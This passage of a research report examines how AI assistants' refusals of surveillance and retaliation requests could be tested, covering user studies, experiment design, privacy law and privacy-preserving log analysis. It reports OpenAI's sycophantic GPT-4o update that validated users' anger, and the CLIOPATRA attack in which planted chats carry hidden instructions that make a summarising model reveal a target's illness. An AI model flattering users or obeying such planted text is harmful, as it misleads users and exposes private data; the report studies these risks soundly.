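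People who ask their own questions also dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see replies from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. In 49,938 comparisons with a single prompt, replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary replies. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to live prices, won 16% of the time. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary replies.

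Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, after adjusting for which model wrote the reply. The extra length may have come from reasons or alternatives, but the study can't separate them because it coded refusals that offered an alternative the same way as flat refusals. Refusals also won slightly more often when a moderation tool had flagged the prompt as harmful (11% against 7%). In harassment, the category closest to retaliation, refusals won 11% of 98 cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%.

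Chatbot Arena votes measure preference, and voters often see a full answer next to the refusal, whereas the husband would see only the refusal. He may hate it and still talk to his wife. One user in the mental health interviews was similarly angry at being told to seek help but later decided that ChatGPT had been right.

Giving reasons may also stop helping once a user has heard several refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate an AI system over 18 questions. The system never refused in some groups and refused occasionally or often in others, with or without a reason. Reasons raised satisfaction with refusals when refusals were infrequent, but not when they were frequent. The only reasons given were that the system lacked information or had found conflicting information. Participants were never told that a request was wrong,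 and a moral explanation might lose its effect faster or more slowly. Still, a test that shows each user one refusal could overstate how well an explanation works on someone who keeps asking.

A developer could also vary how long the assistant keeps offering the alternative. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* compared five pairs of chatbots, and in every pair the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner than its predecessor. The researchers point out that nobody has tested which way of continuing the conversation gets more people to seek help. An experiment could compare a version that drops the offer after the user first declines it with one that asks once why the user doesn't want it.

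### Google's redesigned warning

*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, measured what people did after a message changed, though it studied web searches rather than requests to an AI assistant. The message was in a box that Google has shown above the results of searches for this material since 2013. In the six months to January 2025, the box appeared for about 20 million searches a month, including some by people looking for news stories.

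The old box mainly told people where to report the material. In March 2024, Google held a workshop with ten outside practitioners and academics to redesign it. The new box warned that the material is illegal and harmful and put confidential help first, with buttons for a local service. Reporting hotlines and support for victims came further down.

Google switched whole countries to the new box on February 12, 2025. The main analysis covers nine of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. The researchers left out the UK, where the box already linked to Stop It Now, and South Korea, where Google hadn't found a suitable service. The comparison group was Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google showed no box before or after the change. The data ran from January 17 to May 20 and included 696,653 search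 sessions from the nine countries and 371,673 from the five comparison countries.

The outcome was whether someone who had searched for abuse material did so again in the same session. Since Google hadn't assigned users at random, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that got a new version with the change in a group that did not:

effect = (*T*<sub>after</sub> − *T*<sub>before</sub>) − (*C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>)

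Here *T* is the rate of repeat searching in the countries with the new box, and *C* is the rate in the comparison countries. For example, if *T* fell from 40% to 37% while *C* rose from 40% to 40.8%, the estimated effect would be −3.8 percentage points.

The new box reduced the share of sessions with a further search by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). In the European countries alone, the reduction was 5.6 points (4.3 to 6.9), so the effect was probably smaller elsewhere.

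The method assumes that, without the new box, both groups of countries would have followed parallel trends. A statistical test found no sign of a problem (*p* = 0.33), but it used only about three weeks of pre-launch data, so it could easily have missed one. The European analysis isn't an independent check, because it uses the same five comparison countries.

A third analysis, which would have been more independent, compared people in the treated countries who searched in the local language with people there who didn't get the new box because they searched in another language, such as Spanish in the United States. The researchers couldn't use this analysis because the two groups were already on different trends before the launch.

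News events may also have affected the results. Around the fifth week, Danish police arrested a former politician over abuse material, and Austrian police acted against gangs who attacked gay men and called themselves "pedo-hunters". The researchers think curious people in these countries searched once and stopped, which would lower the rate of repeat searching in the comparison group and make the new box look less effective for a while. They proposed this explanation after seeing the anomaly, although Google's data on popular searches in Denmark support it.

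Across the nine countries, people clicked a help button in only 0.73% of sessions, or about 5,000 sessions. The total number of sessions apparently includes those from before the launch, when the box had no such buttons. If sessions were spread evenly over the period, the rate after the launch was about 0.9%. In the UK, where the box had already linked to help, clicks rose from 0.5% of sessions in the month before the redesign to 1.7% in the month after. This increase suggests that wording and layout matter even when the service is the same, although there was no comparison group.

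Out of 1,000 sessions, about 38 fewer led to another search, while 7 to 9 included a click. Even if everyone who clicked would otherwise have kept searching, the clicks can explain only a small part of that drop. As with reThink, far more people seem to have stopped than to have taken up the offered help.

Visits to the services' websites rose as soon as the new box appeared, by about 58 a day in Germany, 33 in the UK, 6 in Australia, 6 in Canada and 1 in Ireland. The Australian, British and Irish figures count only visits through the box, so they would rise even if the same people had previously found the sites another way. The German estimate is very uncertain, and advertising campaigns may have affected it. Canada's figure covers visits from all sources, so it is the best evidence that more people reached a service.

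The study followed each user for only one session, so someone who closed Google and opened the Tor browser, which hides a user's identity, would look the same in the data as someone who gave up. The redesign also changed the wording, links and layout together, so it's unclear which change mattered. The study compared the new warning with the old one, so the 3.8-point gain leaves out any effect of having a warning at all. Umbach and colleagues recommend that companies introduce such messages in a way that allows a randomised trial.

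The study is reason to expect that, for surveillance requests, a message leading with help can stop a few more people than one leading with rules. The effect is unlikely to be the same size, because Google had filtered the results, which made searching again fairly pointless, whereas the husband can rephrase his request or try another assistant.

### Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply

The closest evidence on retaliation requests comes from *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021), a randomised trial of a Twitter prompt for people in a "hot state", who might regret what they were about to post. When a user tried to send a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive, Twitter showed the text again and asked whether they wanted to review it. The user could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged.

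The trial ran for six weeks from February 26, 2021 and included 219,052 users. Twitter randomly assigned each user to a group when they first wrote a qualifying reply, and kept them in that group from then on. An assistant's developer could do the same when the assistant first declines a user's request, which would exclude the millions of people who never make such a request from the analysis.

Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. The total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven people away.

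After seeing a prompt, users sent the reply unchanged 69% of the time, revised it 22% of the time and cancelled it 9% of the time. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37% were less offensive than the original, 23% had no real change, 18% only disguised a swear word, and 3% were worse. So about 8% of prompts led to a milder reply, and counting every edit as uptake would have given a figure nearly three times as high.

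The prompt had a smaller effect on offensive replies overall than users' reactions to it suggest, because most offensive replies didn't qualify for a prompt. Users in the control group sent 6.2 offensive replies each but wrote only about 2.1 that qualified. Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day, and only for replies in English.

The prompt may have had a lasting effect. Among prompted users, 4.3% fewer wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote five or more. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 20%, which doesn't match its counts.) But the same algorithm chose which replies to prompt and measured the outcome, so some users may just have learned which words to avoid.

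Users also cancelled fewer replies each time they saw the prompt, down from 11% the first time. A short test of a new refusal would probably overstate its effect on users who see it repeatedly.

One of the trial's results has the problem of leaving some users out. Responses to prompted users were offensive 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the control group, and Katsaros and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt calmed whole conversations. But a cancelled reply gets no responses. If users tended to cancel their most provocative replies, the ones they sent would attract less abuse even if the prompt didn't change the tone of anyone's conversations.

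The trial resembles the cooling-off letter more than a refusal, since Twitter still let people post their replies. Most of the replies were probably written to strangers in the middle of an argument. The woman who wants to expose her ex has had time to collect screenshots and name his employer, so a few seconds' pause may be less likely to change her mind. She could also post the same text on another site, where neither Twitter nor an AI developer would see it.

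### How many conversations a test needs

A test can miss a real difference if it includes too few people. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To compare two rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of users in each group has to be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

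The table applies this to two increases: one in clicks, starting from roughly Google's rate, and one in users working on the alternative in the chat, starting from an invented rate of 30%. It assumes that 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a declined surveillance or retaliation request with a redirection, and that each such conversation comes from a different user.

| Outcome | Rates compared | Exposures per version | Conversations for both versions |
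|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a referral | 0.7% and 1.0% | about 14,700 | about 294 million |
| Work on the alternative in the chat | 30% and 35% | about 1,370 | about 27 million |

The first test needs more than ten times as many people because clicks are rare and the difference is only 0.3 points. If exposures were ten times as common, both totals in the last column would be a tenth as large. Nobody has published how common exposures really are, so a developer should measure this before planning a trial.

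Errors in coding what users did increase the required sample size further. With the coding model from the earlier example, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, true rates of 30% and 35% would appear as 31% and 34.5%. Detecting that 3.5-point difference takes about 2,800 users per version, twice as many as with error-free coding.

Testing all five styles at once would also take a very large number of conversations. Suppose the developer compares a flat refusal with each of the other four on a shared outcome, such as whether users ask again, and wants to detect a change from 30% to 35%. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each comparison, which raises the requirement to about 1,950 users per version, or nearly 98 million conversations for the whole test. Starting with two styles that the developer might adopt would make more sense.

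### Giving some users a worse reply

If a developer believes that offering help works better than a flat refusal, it is hard to justify giving half the users the flat refusal. The usual defence is that nobody knows which is better, and that is true here. The offer might help the husband calm down, or it might keep him thinking about his wife's phone for another hour. Developers also change how their assistants refuse without running a trial, so every user gets an untested reply and nobody learns whether it works better.

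The defence is weaker when some users could be in danger. A victim whose question about spyware looks like an abuser's could get hurt if the test assigns her to a version that suggests an honest talk. The developer should exclude conversations that show signs of violence or suicidal thoughts from the random assignment and give those users the safest reply it knows. Some victims will show no such signs, so every version must also be acceptable for a user the assistant has misread.

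The partner can't consent to the experiment, because asking her would reveal the request, yet she bears most of the risk. That is a good reason to compare two reasonable replies rather than withhold help from a control group. The Koko trial avoided withholding help by showing everyone the list of crisis services. The developer should also decide in advance what would end the test early, such as a clear rise in restated requests under one version.

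Google's approach avoided random assignment but still treated people unequally, since users in Denmark got no warning. When a company already plans to release a new version, a fairer method is to randomise the order in which users receive it. Everybody gets the new reply within a few weeks, and the users still waiting serve as the control group. This works for outcomes that appear quickly but not for a counselling appointment a month away.

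Twitter and Google both relied on internal review. Before Twitter's trial, its privacy, policy, legal and research departments reviewed the plan, and staff looked for ways it could go wrong. Zheng and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, had approval from their institution's ethics board and consent from every participant. A developer can't easily ask for consent at the moment of refusal without changing how the user reacts. It could recruit volunteers beforehand and tell them that replies may vary, but people who plan to spy on someone are unlikely to join.

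### When the test rewards the wrong thing

A well-run trial can still lead to a worse assistant if it measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update produced responses aimed at pleasing users, which validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An assistant that behaves this way would be a very poor adviser to a husband who suspects his wife of an affair.

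In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the update, and automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the measures tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. It thinks this probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable replies, though it attributes the problem to several changes acting together.

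A developer that chose refusals by how much people approved of them would face the same pressure. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the most popular reply to a harmful request granted it, and the second most popular only appeared to grant it. Choosing refusals by how much work follows in the chat carries a different risk, because it could favour an assistant that keeps the husband discussing his suspicions for hours.

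OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who later regret what an agreeable assistant encouraged. It would not protect a wife whose husband reads her messages undetected for a year, because he may be satisfied the whole time.

A developer should adopt a new refusal only if more users take up the alternative and users don't ask more often for what the assistant declined. People should also read a sample of conversations from each version, looking for replies that feed a user's suspicion or help them control someone. After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over this kind of concern even when the A/B results look good.

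## How far do privacy and safety limit the tracking of outcomes?

To find out whether a redirection worked, a developer needs a record that connects a refusal with what the user did afterwards. That record can hurt people because it may show that a husband wanted to read his wife's messages, or that a woman suspects her husband of reading hers, and it often contains details about someone who never used the assistant. Privacy law and the danger to victims rule out most attempts to track whether individuals contact a helpline after the chat and what happens to them later. Developers can still count what groups of users do, but the counts for surveillance and retaliation requests will often be too small to compare.

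### The user, the target and people who share a device

Every follow-up question can make the record more damaging to the user. When the husband asks how to read his wife's messages, the log records only what he wanted. If the developer contacts him two weeks later and he replies that he has installed a monitoring app, the log also contains an admission. Secretly monitoring another person is generally illegal, according to *Spyware/ Stalkerware Overview*, a guide for victims of abuse, so the police or his wife's divorce lawyer might want to see his answer.

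A man who asks an assistant to help him monitor his wife may paste in her texts, name the man he suspects and mention where she works. She has no say in whether researchers track what he does next. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) looked for such disclosures in WildChat, one of the public chat collections used in the refusal studies. Their software found identifying details in over 70% of queries, although the people who built the collection had already tried to remove them. Many of these details were harmless, such as the names of characters in stories, but the researchers also found private messages and emails that users had copied in word for word. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive matters, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that the software wasn't designed to detect.

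WildChat's users agreed to share their chats, but the people they wrote about did not. Removing names only partly protects those people. A developer could delete a wife's name from a chat about an affair and still leave enough detail for a neighbour to recognise her.

The third group is anyone who shares the user's device or account. They usually risk only an awkward discovery, but when the user is a victim of abuse, the person sharing the device may be the abuser.

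### When a follow-up reaches the wrong person

Suppose the woman from earlier, who suspects that her husband has put spyware on her phone, asks the assistant about it. The assistant mistakes her question for a surveillance request, declines and suggests a helpline. The *Spyware/ Stalkerware Overview* warns that an abuser may see anything done on a monitored device, including a search for help. Her husband may already have read the chat, and measuring uptake gives him more chances to notice that she is seeking help.

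A follow-up message is the most obvious danger. If a woman's husband is violent, "Did you contact the helpline we suggested?" could appear on her lock screen while he is holding the phone, or arrive in an email account they share. A saved link is less noticeable, but it stays in the chat until she deletes it, and opening it adds the helpline's address to her browser history. A tracking tag can make this worse, since an address ending in "source=ai-refusal" shows that she asked an assistant for something it wouldn't do. If her husband sees any of this, he might take her phone away, or become more violent because she is looking for a way out.

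Asking a user about the outcome only when she next opens the chat avoids sending a notification, but a husband who logs in as her could still see the question. It would be safer to let users choose, when they get the referral, whether anyone may contact them later and how. Most would probably ignore the offer, so the developer would learn little about the average user. But the developer can't reliably tell which users are victims, so it would have to give everyone this choice and accept having less data.

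The guide advises victims to use a device the abuser isn't monitoring. If a woman follows this advice and calls from a friend's phone, she takes up the referral in the safest way, but the developer can't tell from her account or the link in her chat that she called.

### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a developer may record about users in the EU. Article 9 restricts the use of sensitive data, including data about a person's health or sex life, and explicit consent is one of the main exceptions. When a husband chats with an assistant about an affair, he may reveal something about his wife's sex life as well as his own, and he can't consent on her behalf.

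Article 10 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) allows organisations to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. The UK kept this rule, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, explains that an organisation without official authority must meet a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018. It isn't clear that a declined request counts as offence data, since the user may never have acted on it. A survey answer admitting to using spyware is much more likely to count. Counting how often users repeat a request is therefore legally safer than asking them whether they went on to spy.

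The GDPR also gives rights to people whose data came from someone else. Article 14, in the text on EUR-Lex (2016), normally requires an organisation to tell them within a month what kinds of data it holds about them, why, and where the data came from. Read literally, Article 14 would require the developer to tell the wife about her husband's request. An exception applies, particularly for research and statistics, where informing people would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The developer would still have to protect her interests, for example by publishing general information about the study. She could also ask whether the developer holds data about her, which it could look up if it had kept a file on each couple but not if it had kept only totals.

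Tracking referral links may also require users' consent. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, generally requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information already there (quoted in the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice and Consent*). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also applies this rule to tracking links in its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2024). Critics objected during the consultation that a tag in a link neither stores nor reads anything on the device. The article covers information of any kind, not only personal data, so a developer can't assume that a tag is exempt because thousands of users get the same one.

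Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but data that are anonymous for a helpline may not be anonymous for a developer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, define data as anonymous if they don't relate to an identified or identifiable person. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them and what the holder can realistically do with them. Suppose the developer puts a random number in each user's link and the helpline records it. The helpline can't identify the user, but the developer can look the number up in its account records. The reThink partners avoided this problem by keeping separate anonymous datasets, but this meant they couldn't follow anyone from one dataset to the next.

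These rules may change. The consultation on the draft runs until October 30, 2026, and EU institutions are negotiating reforms to the GDPR, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks*.

In the US, more depends on the state and the type of data. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires consent for sharing data that reveal someone's physical or mental health, including health information inferred from other data. A click on a counselling link could qualify. The Federal Trade Commission can act when companies break their privacy promises. In 2023 it accused the online counselling company BetterHelp of promising to keep users' email addresses and answers about their mental health private, then giving them to advertising platforms. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. A developer that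 called its referrals confidential and then shared data on users' clicks with an advertising company could face a similar complaint.

Domestic violence services have stricter duties. Programmes funded under the US Violence Against Women Act generally may not disclose information that identifies a client without the client's written, time-limited consent, but they may share totals. A helpline funded this way could tell a developer that 40 callers mentioned a chatbot last month, but not who they were.

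| Rule | Developer | Company supplying the list of helplines | Helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 9 and 10 | Applies to chats, survey answers and linked records | Applies if it can connect a click to a person | Applies to notes about callers |
| EU rule on tracking links | Applies if it tags links | Applies to tracking on its widget or search page | Applies to tracking on its own site |
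| Washington's health data law | Could apply to clicks that reveal a health condition | Same | Could apply, even to a charity |
| FTC action over broken promises | Applies | Applies | Mostly doesn't apply to charities |
| Violence Against Women Act | Doesn't apply | Normally doesn't apply | Applies if it receives funding under the Act |

### Analysing logs without reading them

Anthropic's Clio, recently renamed Anthropic Insights, is a well-documented way to study large numbers of chats without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

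1. A model answers a set question about each chat, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

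Researchers studying redirections could make the set question "What did the user do after the refusal?", with answers such as "works on the alternative" or "restates the request". Researchers at the University of Oxford have already used the tool for something similar. Their early results, in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), show that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves.

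The third step makes rare requests hard to track. Anthropic sets the minimum to avoid exposing uncommon topics, which might be specific to individuals, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. At the rate assumed earlier, 1 exposure in 10,000 conversations, the Oxford study's sample of about 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 exposures. If the minimum were 50 conversations, these 25 would disappear or perhaps end up in a larger cluster about relationship problems.

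A developer could get around this by first selecting the relevant conversations, as Anthropic did with chats about US politics before the 2024 elections. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a Clio run at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so a run on ten million would be affordable at about $4,900. Ten million conversations would yield about 1,000 exposures. If 18% of those users worked on the alternative, the 180 cases would be well above the minimum. But a test of five styles of refusal would split them into groups of about 36, each below the minimum.

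Withholding small groups doesn't always hide them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining user showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

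The same privacy protection makes errors harder to find. Correcting an uptake rate for coding mistakes requires people to label a sample of real conversations, which this design prevents. Anthropic's partners tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude. Anthropic also warns that its cluster descriptions tend to assume the worst. A description such as "users seeking to control their partners" could include people who only asked a clumsy question. Anthropic adds that it hasn't validated questions about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

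Summaries can leak private details too. *CanaryBench* (2026) tested this by planting distinctive strings in conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the chats, they leaked strings from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically removing identifying text stopped all the leaks the test could detect. The paper recommends a higher minimum for sensitive subjects, which would hide even more of the conversations about surveillance and retaliation.

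These safeguards are weaker against a deliberate attack. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested one on a copy of Clio filled with public chats and invented medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats written to land in the same cluster as the target's. These chats contained hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal the target's illness. The attack worked in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker was almost never wrong when it claimed to know the illness.

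Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats possible but impractical, because the chats would have to get through random sampling and a human review, and it publishes a study's time window only afterwards. In an audit Anthropic commissioned, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover attackers who plant chats, and that outside researchers or people they know might learn a study's details in advance.

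Anthropic assumes that an attacker knows only what a member of the public could find out. But an abusive husband also knows his wife's age, her turns of phrase and what they argued about recently, so he may recognise her in a summary that would mean nothing to a stranger. Her chat is unlikely to be in the sample, but a study of these requests should test whether someone with that kind of knowledge could identify a user from its summaries.

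### How noise affects small counts

Unlike a minimum group size, differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The developer adds random noise to each count so that the published number is almost equally likely whether or not any one person is in the data. The parameter epsilon (*ε*) sets the strength of the guarantee. At *ε* = 0.5, including one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65.

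*Urania* (2025) applies this approach to summaries like Clio's. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), the system adds noise to the size of each cluster and keeps the cluster only if the noisy size is at least 50. The noise is a whole number *z*, positive or negative, with probability

Pr(*z*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup>) / (1 + *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup>) × *e*<sup>−*ε*|*z*|</sup>.

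The noise added to the count has a standard deviation of √(2*e*<sup>−*ε*</sup>) / (1 − *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup>), or about 2.8 at *ε* = 0.5. At that value of *ε*, the published count is exactly right about a quarter of the time and off by five or more about a tenth of the time.

Suppose one version of a referral gets 12 clicks and another gets 18, each from the same number of users. Each count has added noise with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.8, or about 4. This noise alone has a 7% chance of producing a tie or putting the wrong version ahead.

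Chance variation is a bigger problem than the added noise. The difference of 6 between 12 and 18 clicks has a sampling error of about √(12 + 18) = 5.5, so the developer couldn't have concluded much from it even without the noise. The noise raises the error to about 6.8, which is larger than the difference itself.

With ten times the traffic, the counts would be 120 and 180. The sampling error would be about 17.3 and the added noise still 4, for a total of 17.8. The difference of 60 would be clear with or without the privacy protection. The added noise therefore matters most for small counts, which were already weak evidence, and a developer with enough cases for a proper test would lose very little precision.

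This calculation assumes each user contributes at most one click. If the developer counted up to five per person, it would need about five times as much noise. Publishing repeatedly about the same people also weakens the privacy guarantee, since ten reports at *ε* = 0.5 add up to *ε* = 5 in the worst case. One person's data could then change the probability of a set of results by a factor of almost 150.

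### Deleted and temporary chats

Users can often delete a chat, or open a temporary one that the assistant doesn't save to their history. People with something to hide have more reason to do this, whether they are a man who plans to spy on his wife or a woman who is afraid of her husband. A study that uses only the remaining chats will miss these people more often than others.

Deleted chats create the same uncertainty as unanswered surveys. If 300 of 1,000 users delete the chat and 140 of the others worked on the alternative, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. To narrow that range without keeping the text, the developer could classify each chat soon after it ends, add the result to a running total and discard the individual classification. It would still have to tell users about this.

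Measuring later outcomes requires storing user data for longer. To make use of a survey sent two weeks after a refusal, the developer has to keep a record, for at least those two weeks, of which version of the refusal each user saw. The GDPR requires the developer to tell users how long it will store their data, or how it will decide that. It could delete the record as soon as the survey closes and keep only the totals.

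Users' settings also affect which chats are available. Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs, reports that Anthropic extended storage to five years for consumers who let it use their chats for training. A study covering several years would therefore mainly include people who had agreed to this, and they may be less worried about privacy than other users.

### Designs that need little tracking

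Four designs avoid following people without their knowledge.

| Design | What it can show | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each version of a refusal | Whether clicks or restated requests differ between versions | What happens outside the product, and how many clicks came from the same person |
| Referral codes shared by many users | How many visits or calls each version produced | Who they came from, and people who reached the helpline another way |
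| Helplines asking callers how they heard of them | Calls that didn't begin with a click | Callers who forget or won't say, and usually the version they saw |
| A consenting panel | Whether behaviour in the chat predicts behaviour in life | Users who would never agree to take part |

Totals are the easiest to collect, and they are enough to compare versions if the developer assigns users at random. But without a record of who clicked, the developer can't allow for repeat users when it calculates the margin of error.

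With shared codes, everyone who sees one version gets the same web address or phone extension, and everyone who sees the other version gets a different one. The helpline then reports one total for each version. The codes should look ordinary so that a victim's browser history doesn't reveal the referral. This method requires a very large number of displays. The reThink chatbot appeared about 41,000 times for each known contact with the helpline, and at that rate 100 contacts per version would take about 4 million displays of each. Referrals from an AI assistant might lead to contact more often, but nobody has measured this.

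Asking callers leaves no trace on their devices, and it also includes women who phone from a friend's house. Staff should skip the question when a caller is in danger or distress, so the total will be too low.

A panel keeps the most detail, and Anthropic already has some of what it would need to run one. It may combine people's answers to its Interviewer tool with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare a person's answers across studies. But Anthropic also keeps interviews for up to five years, and its safety staff may review any that its systems flag, so a man who has put spyware on his wife's phone has good reason not to mention it.

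Panels can also be dangerous for victims, because an invitation or a payment might reveal to an abuser that they have joined. Researchers could recruit victims through domestic violence services, which know how to contact them safely. But the sample would then leave out victims who have never sought help, the people a referral is meant to reach.

### Does the target's safety justify following users?

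Anthropic already traces some chats to accounts for safety. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the company drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio to look for misuse. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. A developer with such a system could also follow users after a refusal to see whether they ask again in another chat or later admit to spying.

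The best reason to track outcomes is that the wife bears the harm and can't protect herself from a plan she doesn't know about. If a particular refusal mostly leads jealous husbands to use a less careful assistant, a developer that never looks beyond the conversation could keep using that refusal for years. The husband's claim to privacy also seems weaker when he wants to hide an attempt to invade his wife's privacy.

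However, following him for a study does nothing for this wife. It produces a rate, weeks later, that may help the partners of future users. Protecting her would mean warning her or calling the police, where mistakes would be common and could be disastrous. In the earlier example, even a good classifier working only on refusals was wrong about slightly more than half of the conversations it flagged, so most of the people it followed would not have asked to spy on anyone, and some would be victims. If users learned that assistants keep watch on people after a refusal, they might also move to products that don't, which is the displacement the developer was trying to measure.

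Users don't seem to find safety a persuasive reason for sharing their chats. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to each rate 30 scenarios in which an organisation received their conversations. The purpose made no clear difference, and fighting terrorism was no more acceptable than improving the product. People objected more when nobody had told them about the collection and when the data still contained identifying details. Even with consent, anonymised conversations and personal details removed, the estimated rating for a typical scenario was about 41 out of 100, below the neutral midpoint of 50. All the scenarios involved sharing data with someone else, so people may mind less if the developer analyses the chats itself. Tran and colleagues also asked people only about their own conversations, and someone whose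 partner had tried to read her messages might answer differently.

The wife's safety is a fairly good reason to link chats within the same product for a short time. The developer can automatically check whether an account repeats a declined request within a week, then keep only the totals. This adds little to the data the developer already holds and can show that a refusal is making things worse. Her safety is a much weaker reason to follow users to a helpline or ask them about spying without their agreement. That would create a more dangerous record, and researchers could learn much of the same from volunteers and from helplines' own totals.

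## What have AI developers published about uptake?

A search found no published figure for how often users took up the alternative after an AI assistant declined a surveillance or retaliation request. What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about harmful requests is mostly about the assistant's side of the conversation, such as how often its replies were acceptable. Both companies could use data they already hold to count how often users restate the request and how often they work on the alternative. They may have such figures internally, or the search may have missed published ones.

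### What a system card scores

Developers usually publish a system card with each model they release, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, came out on September 1. In one test, Anthropic sent the model harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured how reliably it "declines or safely redirects" them. The harmless response rate is the share of prompts for which the reply didn't facilitate the harm. This rate was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. It was 94.67% through the API, which other companies use to build products, when the model had no standing instructions.

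If a husband asks how to read his wife's messages, a flat refusal and an offer to help him talk to her both count as harmless. The harmless response rate therefore doesn't measure how many refusals gave users an alternative to take up. Li and colleagues found that some models offer an alternative in 4% of their refusals and others in 85%, and two such models could have the same harmless response rate.

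Helping with an alternative can lower a model's score. In one of Anthropic's drug scenarios, the model declined to give an injection dose but then described in detail how to inject more safely. The graders flagged many replies of this kind, including ones that discouraged drug use, because Anthropic grades conservatively to catch more possible failures. An assistant might also lose points if it refused to track a daughter's phone for her father and then explained how location sharing works so that he could ask her to turn it on. A developer that trained only for this score would have a reason to keep its model's redirections short.

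### Tests with simulated users

Anthropic also tests longer conversations, including some about tracking and surveillance. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each topic has its own grading rules, so a surveillance score can't be compared with the score for another topic, such as violent extremism.

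The later turns in these conversations come from a simulated user meant to steer the model towards harm. If a simulated husband keeps asking for his wife's messages, he does so because an expert designed him to, so his persistence is not evidence of how real husbands react.

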